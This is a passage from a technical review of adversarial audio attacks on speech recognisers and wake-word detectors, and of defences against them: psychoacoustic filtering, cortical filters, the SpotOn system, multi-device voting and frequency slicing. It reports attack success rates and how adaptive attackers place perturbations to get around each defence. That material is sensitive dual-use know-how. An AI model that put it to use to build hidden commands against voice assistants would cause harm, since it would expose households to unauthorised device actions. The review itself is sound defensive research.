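Here H is the hearing threshold, including masking, and Φ sets the filter's strength. Suppose a loud vowel raises the threshold at 1,100 Hz to 40 dB. With Φ at zero, the filter deletes a perturbation of 35 dB at that frequency and keeps one of 45 dB, which a listener could hear. With Φ at 12 dB, it deletes everything up to 52 dB, including faint parts of the speech that people can hear. A second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech.

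Mild filtering reduces accuracy only slightly. On 333 test sentences, unmodified Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90%. With both filters on, the rate was 6.10% with Φ at zero and 7.83% with Φ at 14 dB, the strongest setting. Cutting the high and low frequencies without the masking filter improved the rate to 5.55%.

Retraining matters more than these small differences suggest. Kaldi's error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when it was given filtered speech without having been trained on it. The ordinary recogniser had evidently been using details that people can't hear, the same details in which the 2018 attack hid its commands.

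The 2018 attack never worked against the new system, but an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence, did much better. Eisenhofer and colleagues gave this attacker full knowledge of the model and both filters, direct control over the audio file and no limit on loudness. They tried to make the system transcribe 50 speech recordings as "send secret financial report", and kept the least noisy successful version of each.

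| Filter strength Φ | Successful attacks | Average level of the perturbation relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, hidden attack | 37 of 50 | −8.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | −3.4 dB |
| 6 dB | 46 of 50 | +4.7 dB |
| 9 dB | 27 of 50 | +7.1 dB |
| 12 dB | 2 of 50 | +15.6 dB |
| 14 dB | 0 of 50 | none succeeded |

At the mildest setting, every attack worked, and the perturbation was only about 5 dB stronger than in the hidden attack on unmodified Kaldi. The paper's headline figure of 24.33 dB of extra noise compares the hidden attack with the 12 dB setting, where only two files succeeded. In those two files, the perturbation had roughly 36 times as much energy as the speech.

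None of the 50 attempts succeeded against the strongest filter, but this doesn't prove that the filter is safe. A true success rate of nearly 6% would still give that result about one time in twenty, and the researchers concede that other recordings might work. Using the filter also means accepting the 7.83% error rate on genuine speech.

Narrowing the frequency band is a poor substitute for the masking filter. Without the filter, 18 of 20 attacks succeeded when the band was limited to 300 to 5,000 Hz, and 11 of 20 succeeded when it was limited to 300 to 3,000 Hz. The attacker put the perturbation into the frequencies that remained.

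In the listening study, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of the recordings. They could easily tell attacks on the filtered system from untouched audio and from attacks on unmodified Kaldi. For speech, the version of the recording and the listener's age, gender and language together explained 82% of the variation in ratings. Adding the type of listening device barely changed that figure, so the result probably doesn't depend on good headphones. But people rating sound quality listen for faults, which people using a voice assistant at home may not do.

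### A hearing model for the wake word

Kaldi transcribes whole sentences, so the results might not carry over to a small keyword model. In *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested a related idea on a network that Amazon researchers had published for detecting "Alexa". They added 48 fixed filters modelled on measurements of nerve cells in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. These filters respond to how speech changes across pitch and time, and much less to steady noise.

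The researchers used universal perturbations to attack both versions of the network, with full knowledge of each. At the same level of distortion, the attacks were always less effective against the version with the extra filters. That version also lost less of its ability to detect the wake word when attacked with music like that of Li and colleagues.

The effect on genuine users depended on the threshold. When the researchers allowed one false activation in ten hours, the original network missed 7% of wake words and the modified one missed 10%. For someone who says "Alexa" 20 times a day, that is two misses a day instead of 1.4. When they allowed one false activation an hour, both networks missed 5%, but few households would put up with 24 false activations a day.

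People could hear the attack noise even when it was 25 dB quieter than the speech, but they could still understand the speech clearly. Kavalerov and colleagues reported no tests with attacks played through a loudspeaker in a room, so the experiment shows only that the filters weaken attacks supplied as digital audio.

### Sounds that seem plausible

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that an adversarial perturbation can be audible, as long as a listener could believe it came from an ordinary source such as a bad phone line. It must also pass any checks the defender applies in the processing steps before the model, a requirement most attack research had ignored. Their experiments concern speaker identification, in which a model decides who is talking, but the argument applies equally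 to keyword spotting.

They propose three such checks. One turns the spectrogram, the recogniser's internal picture of the sound, back into audio so that a person can hear what the model received. This might make a command buried in noise intelligible, but they didn't test it. Another looks for a mathematical symmetry that the spectrogram of every real sound has. It takes one line of code and catches attackers who alter the spectrogram inside the computer. It can't detect an attack played through a loudspeaker, because any sound that has travelled through air has the symmetry.

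The remaining check is a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies and can also help against some ultrasound attacks. The researchers tested it on an attack that hid its perturbation between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, where human hearing is less sensitive. The attack cut the model's accuracy to 31.3%. Removing everything above 7,000 Hz brought accuracy back to 79.3%, and removing everything above 6,500 Hz brought it to 92%. However, the attacker in this test hadn't adapted to the filter and could have used lower frequencies.

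An attacker who knows about a check can often work around it. Travers and colleagues designed an attack to fool the model while keeping changes to the spectrogram small. For the same loss of accuracy, their attack halved the change in the spectrogram and increased the change in the waveform by only a quarter. A defender who looks for unusual spectrograms would need a check twice as sensitive to catch it. Attackers without access to the system found this much harder and needed perturbations 10 to 100 times larger.

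To find out what people consider plausible, the researchers gave online workers a short training with six examples, then played them 30 recordings. They kept the answers of 119 of the 150 participants. Listeners rated 93.7% of commands hidden in songs as abnormal, but they also rated 46% of noisy genuine speech and 30% of randomly chosen genuine speech that way. Listeners rated the quietest attacks as normal almost as often as clean speech and more often than the random genuine recordings, partly because the researchers chose clean recordings to build the attacks on.

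A check that rejects whatever sounds odd would therefore reject many real users. If 10 of 10,000 activations came from commands hidden in songs, listeners would, at these rates, flag about nine of the attacks and about 3,000 genuine recordings, so only one flag in roughly 320 would be correct. An automatic test that relied on the same cues would have the same problem, so it needs evidence that noisy kitchens and hoarse voices don't also produce.

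### SpotOn and the small device

Most of these defences are designed for a powerful computer. In *SpotOn*, Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen set out to protect a keyword spotter on inexpensive hardware. Their system filters each recording, classifies it with a robust model and checks whether somebody is using the device to develop an attack.

The filter splits the waveform into its frequencies over time. It discards the phase, which describes how the waves line up, and compresses the remaining magnitudes into mel bands like those that keyword spotters use. It then estimates the missing detail and rebuilds a waveform. The device calculates its usual features from this rebuilt waveform. A perturbation that depends on fine detail may not survive. The usual features ignore phase anyway, so most of the benefit presumably comes from the compression and the imperfect rebuilding.

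The model is a transformer, a neural network that weighs different parts of the recording against one another. Jabbeen and colleagues chose it after comparing eight kinds of network. Under a black-box attack, the transformer classified 58% of the altered recordings correctly, while the other seven classified between 1% and 17% correctly.

The system was tested on recordings of ten short words, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", to measure how often it still recognised the original word after an attack. The black-box attacker saw only the device's predicted word. The grey-box attacker also saw the probability of each word, and the white-box attacker had full knowledge of the transformer.

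| Attack | Transformer alone | With the filter | Smaller transformer with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 58% | 82% | 74% |
| Grey-box | 99% | 79% | 73% |
| White-box | 10% | 91% | 87% |

The filter made the system worse against the grey-box attack. The attacker only wanted the device to mistake the word for any other word, so the filter's own distortion may have helped the attack. The size of the loss is uncertain because another table in the paper lists the unfiltered transformer at 90% against this attack, not 99%.

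The white-box result, though seemingly the filter's best, is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it. The researchers apparently designed that attack against the transformer alone and added the filter afterwards. In the *Dompteur* experiments, an attack designed without the filter never worked, while one designed with it succeeded in all 50 cases at the mildest setting. SpotOn's 91% could fall just as sharply against an attack designed with its filter in mind.

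All three attacks were also digital. The paper describes an attacker who plays noise from a remote loudspeaker while the user speaks, but reports no test over the air. A room would probably weaken the perturbations, but it would also change the genuine speech, and nobody has measured how well the filter works on speech with echoes. Every recording contained one of the ten words, so the tests didn't measure how often other speech or music would wake a device.

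The paper reports 98% accuracy for SpotOn on genuine speech, but that figure also needs some caution. The paper's table lists the transformer at 94.69% without the filter, and the text says only that accuracy stays above 95% with it. At 94.69%, the device would get about one word in 19 wrong with no attacker present, compared with one in 50 at 98%.

The experiments also bear on whether adversarial perturbations transfer between models, which the studies of full transcription left unresolved. Perturbations from the black-box attack mostly failed on other keyword models. Those made for one simple network reduced its accuracy to 11%, but the other networks' accuracy stayed between 61% and 89%. The grey-box perturbations worked about as well on most other models as on the one they were made for, with the transformer as the main exception. Perturbations that cause any error evidently transfer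 more easily than those that cause a chosen one, which is consistent with the music that stopped an Echo from waking.

### Watching for repeated queries

A black-box attacker has to find a working recording by trial and error. The attack in the SpotOn tests needed 240 slightly different versions of a recording on average, and Yakura and Sakuma played thousands of clips to find their most reliable files. SpotOn therefore stores a fingerprint of each sound, a compact set of codes that describe it, and compares each new fingerprint with earlier ones. If too many codes match, the device withholds its answer so the attacker can't learn whether the latest change helped.

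In a test with 100 recordings, this method detected 99% of the attacks after an average of five queries. The researchers found no matches among legitimate recordings. That makes sense for live speech, because people never say a word exactly the same way twice. But replaying the same advertisement or children's song at home might cause false alarms.

The method protects only the device on which the attacker experiments. An attacker who builds a similar model on a computer, as Li and colleagues did for the Echo, never has to query a protected device. The method could also be abused. Jabbeen and colleagues write that the device stops responding to further audio once it detects an attack, so anyone able to play the same clip a few times could perhaps make it stop responding to its owner.

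On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that the researchers compare to a smart speaker, SpotOn took 800 milliseconds to process one second of sound. The fingerprint check took 550 milliseconds and ran at the same time as the filter and the smaller transformer, which took 423 and 115 milliseconds. The device can keep up with continuous sound, but the user waits almost a second longer for a response and the processor is rarely idle.

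A watch-sized device couldn't process sound as fast as it arrived, because the transformer alone took more than five seconds for each second of sound on the smallest hardware the researchers tried. They suggest storing incoming sound in six one-second buffers, which would work for an isolated command. With continuous listening, the delay would grow by more than four seconds for each second of sound, so the device would need another way to decide when to run the model.

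### When people can hear the attack

Filters modelled on hearing are based on the premise that an attack fails if people can hear it. This assumes that somebody is there to hear the attack, recognises it as a threat and can still respond.

Making an attack audible helps only if someone is there to hear it. An attacker who controls a television or computer in the house can wait until the owners leave for work and play the sound as loudly as the loudspeaker allows. The strongest *Dompteur* filter would still stop many perturbations, because it makes them hard to create at any volume. But the attacker can instead play an ordinary recording of "Alexa, open the garage", which contains the sounds that the filter is meant to keep. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can always replace the input with the spoken command. Stopping that requires checking where the sound came from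 or whether a person produced it.

Attacks on music are harder to judge because people may hear the perturbation without finding it suspicious. In the *Dompteur* tests with music, 45 of 50 attacks succeeded with Φ at 6 dB, and the perturbation was on average 16 dB weaker than the music. The researchers caution that music's large swings in loudness inflate this difference, and that the altered clips sounded about as distorted as the altered speech. With Φ at 12 dB, only three of 50 attacks succeeded. A strong filter therefore helps with music mainly by preventing attacks, rather than by making them more noticeable.

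The listeners in the experiment by Travers and colleagues seemed very good at spotting commands hidden in songs, but they were judging recordings for a system that identifies speakers, where any song is out of place. In a living room, a song is normal, and a strange crackle could be a bad connection or a deliberate effect. According to a survey that the paper cites, more than 60% of people noticed noise in songs from the Devil's Whisper attack, but people can notice noise without realising that it contains an instruction to unlock a door.

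Even a listener who becomes suspicious may be too late to stop a short command, since the assistant can carry it out within seconds. A spoken confirmation from the device would probably be a clearer warning than the noise itself. When music blocks the wake word, the device gives no confirmation, so the owner hears only the guitar music and will probably just repeat "Alexa" more loudly.

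## Voting among microphones in different places

A check can also use recordings from other microphones. A phone on the table and a laptop across the room record different versions of the same sound. Ahmed and colleagues built EKOS (Ensemble for KeywOrd Spotting) to use those differences. When the main assistant detects a keyword, other devices in the room check their own recordings, and a majority vote determines whether the assistant wakes. EKOS can also give each device different frequencies to listen to, but the vote works without that.

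Room impulse response, background noise and microphone characteristics differ between devices. For example, a phone beside the refrigerator records more hum than a laptop on the sofa. A sound that is barely recognized as "Alexa" in one place may therefore not be recognized in another.

Suppose each of five devices wrongly accepts 10% of the sounds that resemble "Alexa", and that their errors are independent, so that an error by one device reveals nothing about the others. The chance that at least three are wrong together is

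10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

If five devices each activate falsely 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the rate to 0.9%. If all five always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%. If a sound fools each device 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the vote raises the rate to 84%.

### From one detection to a vote

The household installs an app on its phones, tablets and computers, which share a wireless network with the assistant. Each of these devices keeps recent sound in a buffer, but only the main assistant continuously searches for keywords.

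When the main assistant detects a keyword, it sends a request to all the other devices at once. Each runs its own keyword model on the buffered sound and returns only the word it detected, without a score or a recording. The assistant accepts the word with the most votes. A phone should have room to store the models. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental triggers by Schönherr and colleagues, found that an Echo's model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 MB.

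Because EKOS combines votes rather than waveforms, the devices don't need precisely synchronised clocks. *Challenges and Opportunities in Multi-device Speech Processing* (2022) describes the alternative of treating separate devices as one large microphone array, which can cancel interfering sounds. Voting is simpler but discards information, because a device whose score fell just below the threshold casts the same vote as one that recorded nothing useful.

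The other devices vote only after the main assistant detects the wake word, so the vote can't recover a word that the main assistant missed. If the main assistant stands beside a running tap and misses "Alexa", it never queries the phone in the owner's hand, even if the phone recorded the word clearly. The vote can only block activations, and it adds a false rejection whenever the other devices outvote a correct detection.

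*Challenges and Opportunities in Multi-device Speech Processing* suggests that using several devices could reduce both kinds of error. For EKOS to reduce both, any device would have to be able to start a vote, so every phone would need to run its keyword spotter all day.

Other systems already compare what several devices have recorded, but they do so to choose which device should respond. In *Competitive Wakeup Scheme for Distributed Devices* (2020), each device measures the energy of the wake word and sends the result to a master device, which selects the device that seems closest to the user. *End-to-end Alexa Device Arbitration* (Barber, Fan and Zhang, 2021) describes a neural network trained to make the same choice. This stops several speakers from answering at once, but it offers no protection against a false activation. If an attack wakes only the speaker beside the television, that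 speaker will answer because no other device is competing with it.

### Simulated rooms and six real devices

Ahmed and colleagues first tested the vote on one-second recordings of short words. The models had to classify each recording as one of ten words, silence or an unknown word. The researchers simulated 1,000 combinations of room size, loudspeaker position and microphone position, and gave each device in a vote a different combination. The table lists the share of recordings classified correctly, averaged over 20 runs.

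| Keyword model | Audio file, no room | One device | Three devices | Five devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC-ResNet8 | 96.50% | 92.99% | 93.85% | 94.52% |
| TC-ResNet14 | 96.43% | 91.74% | 93.71% | 94.13% |
| TC-ResNet2D8 | 96.85% | 84.64% | 86.27% | 86.97% |
| DS-CNN-M | 94.61% | 82.53% | 84.31% | 84.12% |
| Random mix of models | – | – | 95.13% | 95.14% |

TC-ResNet8's accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points in the room, and voting among five devices recovered 1.5 of those points. Across the table, most of the gain came from the first three devices. Voting also reduced the standard deviation between runs, from 1.19 points with one TC-ResNet8 device to 0.43 with five, so a badly placed microphone had less effect.

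The choice of model mattered more than the number of microphones. A single device with TC-ResNet8 was far more accurate than five with DS-CNN-M, although the two models' accuracy on audio files differed by less than two points. A designer with a limited budget should probably train a model that stays accurate despite echoes before adding more devices.

The researchers then placed two laptops, a tablet, two phones and a desktop computer with a directional microphone in a 14.2 by 7 metre laboratory. One loudspeaker played 3,081 test recordings while another played background noise at half the volume. They tried four kinds of noise: the laboratory's hum and typing, pop songs, classical music, and a set of recordings that included running water, dishwashing and a miaowing cat.

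The vote was more accurate than any single device under all four kinds of noise. The laptops nearest the loudspeaker and the computer with the directional microphone did well on their own. But the comparison favours the vote somewhat. Each device's own result was an average over four keyword models, some of them weak, while the vote combined different models, so that some could make up for the errors of others. Part of the improvement therefore came from mixing models rather than spreading out the microphones.

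Accuracy in these tests is also only an indirect measure of false activations. Mistaking "left" for "right" lowers a model's accuracy, but the tests don't measure how often the model would falsely activate during an evening of television.

### Five Echo speakers

Ahmed and colleagues addressed that question more directly in a test with commercial assistants. They put four Echo Dots and an older, tower-shaped Echo around a loudspeaker, one Dot at 0.7 m and the others at 2.6 to 3 m, and used light sensors to detect when each device's ring lit up. The loudspeaker played genuine wake words and a large set of sounds that earlier researchers had found or designed to trigger assistants by mistake, so the false activation counts are much higher than a household would see.

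The researchers tested the Echos offline, where only the model on the device made the decision, and online, with Amazon's cloud verification. EKOS is meant to vote before the assistant uploads anything, so the offline results better indicate its effect on privacy. The table compares the vote with the single Echo that had the highest accuracy in each test.

| Wake word | Errors by the vote | Errors by the most accurate single Echo |
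|---|---|---|
| "Alexa", offline | 29 (8 missed, 21 false) | 34 (12 missed, 22 false), Dot 4 |
| "Alexa", online | 15 (6 missed, 9 false) | 22 (8 missed, 14 false), Dot 2 |
| "Amazon", offline | 57 (34 missed, 23 false) | 67 (61 missed, 6 false), Dot 4 |
| "Amazon", online | 59 (37 missed, 22 false) | 58 (36 missed, 22 false), Dot 3 |
| "Computer", offline | 217 (89 missed, 128 false) | 191 (55 missed, 136 false), Dot 2 |
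| "Computer", online | 175 (100 missed, 75 false) | 146 (91 missed, 55 false), Dot 3 |
| "Echo", offline | 53 (22 missed, 31 false) | 49 (26 missed, 23 false), Dot 2 |
| "Echo", online | 52 (28 missed, 24 false) | 65 (16 missed, 49 false), Dot 1 |

The vote made fewer errors in four of the eight tests. It made more errors in both tests for "Computer" and in the offline test for "Echo", but fewer in the online test for "Echo". The paper's main text claims a stronger offline result, saying that the vote beat all five devices for every word except "Computer". Ahmed (2024), in *Trustworthy User-Machine Interactions*, more carefully describes the "Echo" result as very close to Dot 2's.

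Differences of a few errors mean little. The tower wrongly woke to 156 of the sounds resembling "Computer" offline and 202 online. Cloud verification can't add activations, so something else must have changed between the sessions.

Still, comparing the vote with the best single Echo understates its benefit, because an owner can't know in advance which Echo will do best. Each of the four Dots was the most accurate in at least one test. Dot 1, closest to the loudspeaker, detected many genuine keywords but also had more false activations than any other device in five of the eight tests. Offline, it woke to 326 of the sounds resembling "Computer", while the vote accepted only 128. The vote detected almost as many genuine keywords, 174 compared with Dot 1's 181. Voting would therefore be a large improvement for a household whose main assistant is the one nearest the television.

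A device that seldom wakes can also score high on accuracy. The test for "Alexa" had 985 sounds that should not wake the device and 69 genuine keywords, so a device that never woke would have been 93.5% accurate. Dot 4 had the best single result for "Amazon" offline mostly because it rarely woke. It had only six false activations but missed 61 of 147 keywords.

The choice of recordings also limits what the test can show about missed keywords. The researchers discarded genuine recordings that woke none of the five devices, and they used synthetic voices for "Alexa" because they found no human recordings of the word in their speech collections.

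The vote in this test also differed from EKOS's own procedure because it counted any three of the five Echos, even without the main assistant. With Dot 4 as the main assistant, EKOS could have accepted at most 93 of the 263 genuine recordings of "Computer" offline, because Dot 4 detected no more than that, while the vote in the table accepted 174.

### Mistakes that devices share

One can use the same results to test whether devices make errors independently, by calculating from each device's error rates how well a vote of five would perform if they did, and comparing that with the vote's actual performance.

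| Test | Single devices | Vote, if independent | Vote, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC-ResNet8 in simulated rooms, errors | 7.0% | at most 0.3% | 5.5% |
| "Alexa" offline, false activations out of 985 | 22 to 44 | 0.4 | 21 |
| "Computer" offline, false activations out of 1,738 | 71 to 326 | 11 | 128 |
| "Alexa" offline, detected out of 69 | 51 to 68 | 68 | 61 |
| "Computer" offline, detected out of 263 | 93 to 208 | 198 | 174 |

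The assumption that the Echos err independently is far from true. If it were true, a majority would almost never have agreed on a false "Alexa", but this happened 21 times. The Echos also missed some of the same genuine keywords.

This is probably because much of the error comes from the sound itself. "Alex" sounds like "Alexa" anywhere in the room, and a mumbled keyword is unclear at every microphone. The models probably shared weaknesses too, since the four Dots were of the same generation and presumably ran the same software. Moving a microphone changes the echoes and noise it picks up, so voting mainly corrects errors they cause.

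Different keyword models should make more varied mistakes than copies of one model. In the simulated rooms, mixing models raised the accuracy of a vote among five devices from 94.52%, the best result with a single model, to 95.14%. The vote was still wrong on nearly 5% of the recordings.

### A hidden command at two distances

A vote may stop an adversarial sound more easily than it stops "Alex", because the attacker often relies on details that change with position. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) hid commands in songs and used them against several commercial assistants. All ten commands they tried on the Amazon Echo succeeded, but a command counted as successful if the device obeyed it at least twice in up to 30 plays. One command worked from as far as 2 m, but two others, tested at 5 to 15 cm, worked in only seven and three of ten plays.

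None of the participants in the listening study recognised a command in the songs on first hearing, and only about 3% of those who heard the Echo clips did after a second play.

Ahmed and colleagues played clips from this attack, made for the wake word "Echo", to their five devices, first at the mixed distances of the earlier test and then with every device 1 m from the loudspeaker.

| Device | Success rate at mixed distances | Success rate at 1 m |
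|---|---|---|
| Dot 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Dot 2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Dot 3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Dot 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tower | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Vote of three in five | 0 | 0.45 |

When the Echos were at mixed distances from the loudspeaker, the vote blocked every attack, because an activation needed three devices to wake and only two ever did. This protection depended on the loudspeaker being near one Echo and far from the rest.

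At 1 m, the vote gave little protection. Attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.45 against the vote, compared with 0.47 on average against a single device. The vote would have helped an owner whose main assistant was the tower and hurt one whose main assistant was Dot 3, although EKOS's rule that the main assistant must wake first would have limited that harm.

If the errors were independent at this distance, the chance of three or more wake-ups would be the sum over every combination of at least three devices. Dot 4 never woke, which leaves five combinations:

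| Devices that woke | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dots 1 and 2, tower | 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.85 · 0.9 = 0.321 |
| Dots 1, 2 and 3, tower | 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.15 · 0.9 = 0.057 |
| Dots 2 and 3, tower | 0.4 · 0.7 · 0.15 · 0.9 = 0.038 |
| Dots 1 and 3, tower | 0.6 · 0.3 · 0.15 · 0.9 = 0.024 |
| Dots 1, 2 and 3 | 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.15 · 0.1 = 0.006 |
| Total | 0.446 |

The predicted rate of 0.446 is very close to the measured 0.45. With the same individual rates, the vote's rate could have been anywhere from 0.20 to 0.725, depending on how often the devices woke together. But the match could be luck, because the rates all come in steps of 0.05, which suggests only about 20 plays. In 20 plays, a true rate of 0.45 would give between 5 and 13 successes about 95% of the time.

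This result is consistent with the shared mistakes in the earlier tests. Some of the hundreds of sounds in those tests resembled the keyword far more than others, so the devices tended to fail on the same ones. Here the researchers repeated a few clips, and the variation came largely from chance differences between plays. Errors can be independent from one play to the next, but this independence doesn't help much when three devices each wake more than half the time.

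In the first arrangement, the attack's success evidently depended largely on distance. Moving Dot 2 from 3 m to 1 m raised the success rate from 0 to 0.7, and moving the tower from 2.6 m to 1 m raised it from 0.1 to 0.9. Dot 4 never woke at either distance, so the position or the device also mattered. In open air, a sound is about 13 dB weaker at 3 m than at 0.7 m. An attacker could offset some of that loss by playing the song louder, or could choose a loudspeaker in the middle of the room.

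The test measures how much position alone helps against an attacker who doesn't know about the other devices. The attack wasn't designed to defeat a vote, and the Echos had no frequency filters or varied models to make a vote harder to defeat.

Several microphones in one speaker are a poor substitute for several devices, probably because an attack sound that is loud at one of the microphones is loud at all of them. Ahmed and colleagues simulated votes among four or seven microphones on a circle with a 5 cm radius, with the frequency filters switched on. The votes classified 87% to 93% of ordinary recordings correctly, and seven microphones were not consistently better than four. Such a speaker is still more convenient than an app on every phone.

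### Devices that vote wrongly or not at all

EKOS also assumes that the other devices are trustworthy. A phone infected with malware could vote "Alexa" every time. In the example where five honest devices each independently accept 10% of sounds wrongly, the vote wrongly accepts 0.9% of them. If one device is corrupted, an attack needs only two of the four honest votes, and the rate rises to 5.2%. With two corrupted devices, it rises to 27%. Three corrupted devices can approve any activation that the main assistant begins.

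Ahmed and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every participating device is trusted, and their experiments don't test it. That assumption is weaker if a household installs the app on a visitor's phone or an old tablet that lacks security updates. An attacker on the home network who can forge votes might also weaken it, unless the assistant checks which device sent each vote.

A harmless device can also make the vote reject genuine keywords if it is in the wrong place. If five devices each independently detect 90% of the keywords the owner says, a majority vote accepts 99.1% of them. If one phone is in a coat pocket and detects nothing, the vote accepts 94.8%, and with two such phones it accepts 73%. The main assistant must also detect the word first, which lowers the first two figures to about 90% and 87%. The third stays at 73% because a majority already requires all three remaining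 devices to detect the word.

The researchers therefore recommend that the system regularly check how far away each device is and exclude those that are too distant, though they didn't build this check. It would keep a phone in the bedroom from blocking a request made in the kitchen. But it could also exclude the distant microphones that stopped Devil's Whisper in the mixed arrangement, so a designer would have to consider both the owner's voice and the attacker's loudspeaker when setting the distance limit.

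The loudspeaker that plays the attack may belong to one of the voting devices. Ahmed and colleagues list smart televisions among the devices that could vote, and their attacker hides commands in audio that people play on television. A television with a microphone would record the attack from a few centimetres away, where it is strongest. The system could ignore votes from any device that is playing sound, but a home with few microphones might then have too few votes left to overrule the assistant.

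## Splitting the speech spectrum among several keyword models

Voting helps only when the devices make different mistakes, and an attack that is loud at every microphone can fool most of them at once. Ahmed and colleagues therefore added another source of variety to EKOS, which they call feature slicing. A filter removes most of a recording's frequencies before the recording reaches a keyword model, and different models receive different parts of the spectrum. They designed feature slicing specifically against adversarial audio, so a household that worries only about accidental activations can leave it off.

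Slicing works because speech repeats information across frequencies. When someone says a vowel, the vocal cords vibrate perhaps 120 times a second, which produces a tone at 120 Hz and harmonics at 240, 360, 480 Hz and so on. The harmonics start, stop and change pitch together, so a listener can follow a word from only some of them. Callers can understand each other over a traditional telephone line, which carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, less than half the range that EKOS divides up.

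The repetition is far from perfect. Most of what distinguishes one vowel from another lies below about 3,000 Hz, while much of the hiss in the "x" of "Alexa" lies above 4,000 Hz. Ahmed and colleagues describe the harmonics as replicas of the spoken content, but they note that low frequencies carry more information than high ones.

### Six bands and nine filters

EKOS divides the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into three low bands and three high bands. The lowest is 750 Hz wide, and each one above it is 250 Hz wider than the last. Neighbouring bands overlap by 50 Hz. Each of the nine filters passes a different combination of one low band and one high band. The table shows how much of the spectrum each filter passes.

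| Low band | With 2,850–4,350 Hz | With 4,300–6,050 Hz | With 6,000–8,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–750 Hz | 2,250 Hz | 2,500 Hz | 2,750 Hz |
| 700–1,700 Hz | 2,500 Hz | 2,750 Hz | 3,000 Hz |
| 1,650–2,900 Hz | 2,700 Hz | 3,000 Hz | 3,250 Hz |

Each model therefore receives between 28% and 41% of the spectrum. Narrower filters would force an attacker to fit the perturbation into a smaller range, where it is harder to hide, but they would also remove more of the speech and cause more errors on genuine words.

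The overlap between filters is also a compromise. If all nine filters shared a band, an attacker could put the whole perturbation there and reach every model. With no overlap, the spectrum would have room for only a few filters, and the attacker could build a separate perturbation for each and add them together. In EKOS, each band appears in three of the nine filters.

The researchers trained a separate model for every combination of filter and neural network architecture (the network's layout), which made 36 combinations with the four architectures in their main tests. While EKOS is running, each device picks one or more filters at random and assigns a random architecture to each. It draws again after an interval that it sets independently of the other devices. The selected models then vote as before.

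### Three models to satisfy at once

Suppose five devices each run one model. For device i, let gᵢ be the filter, Fᵢ the model and hᵢ the room impulse response. An attacker who wants the output y has to find the smallest perturbation δ for which

Fᵢ((s + δ) ∗ hᵢ ∗ gᵢ) = y

holds for at least three of the five devices. Without EKOS, the attacker has to satisfy only one such condition. The argument that EKOS is more robust rests on the claim that three conditions require a larger perturbation than one.

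Part of this follows from logic alone, because fooling a majority of the five models can't be easier than fooling the third-hardest one. If the models, attacked one at a time, require perturbations of size 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then any perturbation that fools three of them must have a size of at least 3.

But the perturbation of size 3 might also fool the two weaker models, in which case the vote is no harder to defeat than the middle model alone. Also, all five sizes are for models that receive only part of the spectrum. If an ordinary model that receives the full spectrum requires a perturbation of size 4, replacing it with these five could make the assistant easier to attack.

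Ahmed and colleagues use the models' gradients to close the first gap. A model's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the sound raises the target word's score fastest. If three models have the same gradient, one change can raise the score on all of them. They write that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to fool the vote only when the gradients are linearly independent, meaning no gradient is a combination of the others.

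A simplified example suggests that independence is not enough. Assume that each model's score rises in a straight line along its gradient, that each model alone requires a perturbation of size 1, and that the angle between any two gradients is θ. The smallest perturbation that fools all three then has the size

√(3 / (1 + 2 cos θ))

When the gradients are 90 degrees apart, the perturbation must be 1.73 times as large, which takes three times as much energy. At 60 degrees it must be 1.22 times as large. At 10 degrees the gradients are still linearly independent, but the perturbation needs to be only half a percent larger. The protection therefore depends on the size of the angle, which the design does not control. Real networks are also nonlinear, so their gradients change direction as the perturbation grows.

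The other premise is that attacks transfer poorly between the models. Ahmed and colleagues checked this by attacking one model and testing the resulting audio on others. They did this across nine architectures with the same filter and nine filters with the same architecture. They report poor transfer, even though the perturbations were strong enough to reduce the attacked models to near-random guessing, and conjecture that the small overlap between filters is part of the reason.

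This evidence is relevant, but it concerns attacks made for a single model. An attacker who knows about the vote would design one perturbation for several models from the start. That perturbation could be easy to make even if single-model attacks rarely transfer, because those attacks weren't designed to work on other models. Transfer also depends on the type of attack, as the SpotOn tests showed.

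The voting rule makes the attacker's task slightly easier than the argument implies. EKOS accepts the word with the most votes, and two of the five votes can be enough when there are at least four possible answers. If two models output "Alexa" and the other three output "unknown", "silence" and "stop", the assistant wakes. Requiring at least three votes for the wake word would prevent this but also reject some genuine keywords.

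### What "provably" covers

Ahmed and colleagues claim in their abstract that EKOS will "provably force the adversary to modify more of the frequency spectrum", which is more than their argument supports. The paper contains no theorem to that effect. They introduce the central step, from more conditions to a larger perturbation, with the word "intuitively", and they write that their design encourages independent gradients, not that it guarantees them.

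Two narrower claims need no experimental support. First, adding conditions that an attack must meet can never make the smallest successful perturbation smaller. Second, if a filter completely removes a band, a perturbation confined to that band can't affect the model behind the filter, so an attacker must put some energy into at least one band that reaches each model the attack is meant to fool.

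The second statement guarantees less than it seems to, because the filters share bands. When five devices draw their filters independently, there is a 63% chance that at least three share a low band, and the same chance that at least three share a high band. In 86% of draws, at least one of the six bands reaches three or more of the five models. In those cases, an attacker who knew the draw could in principle reach a majority of the models using only that band.

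An attacker who doesn't know the draw has to cover more of the spectrum, but not all of it:

| Where the attacker puts the perturbation | Filters it reaches | Chance of reaching at least three of five models |
|---|---|---|
| One band, such as 0–750 Hz | 3 of 9 | 21% |
| One low and one high band | 5 of 9 | 60% |
| The two lowest bands, 0–1,700 Hz | 6 of 9 | 79% |
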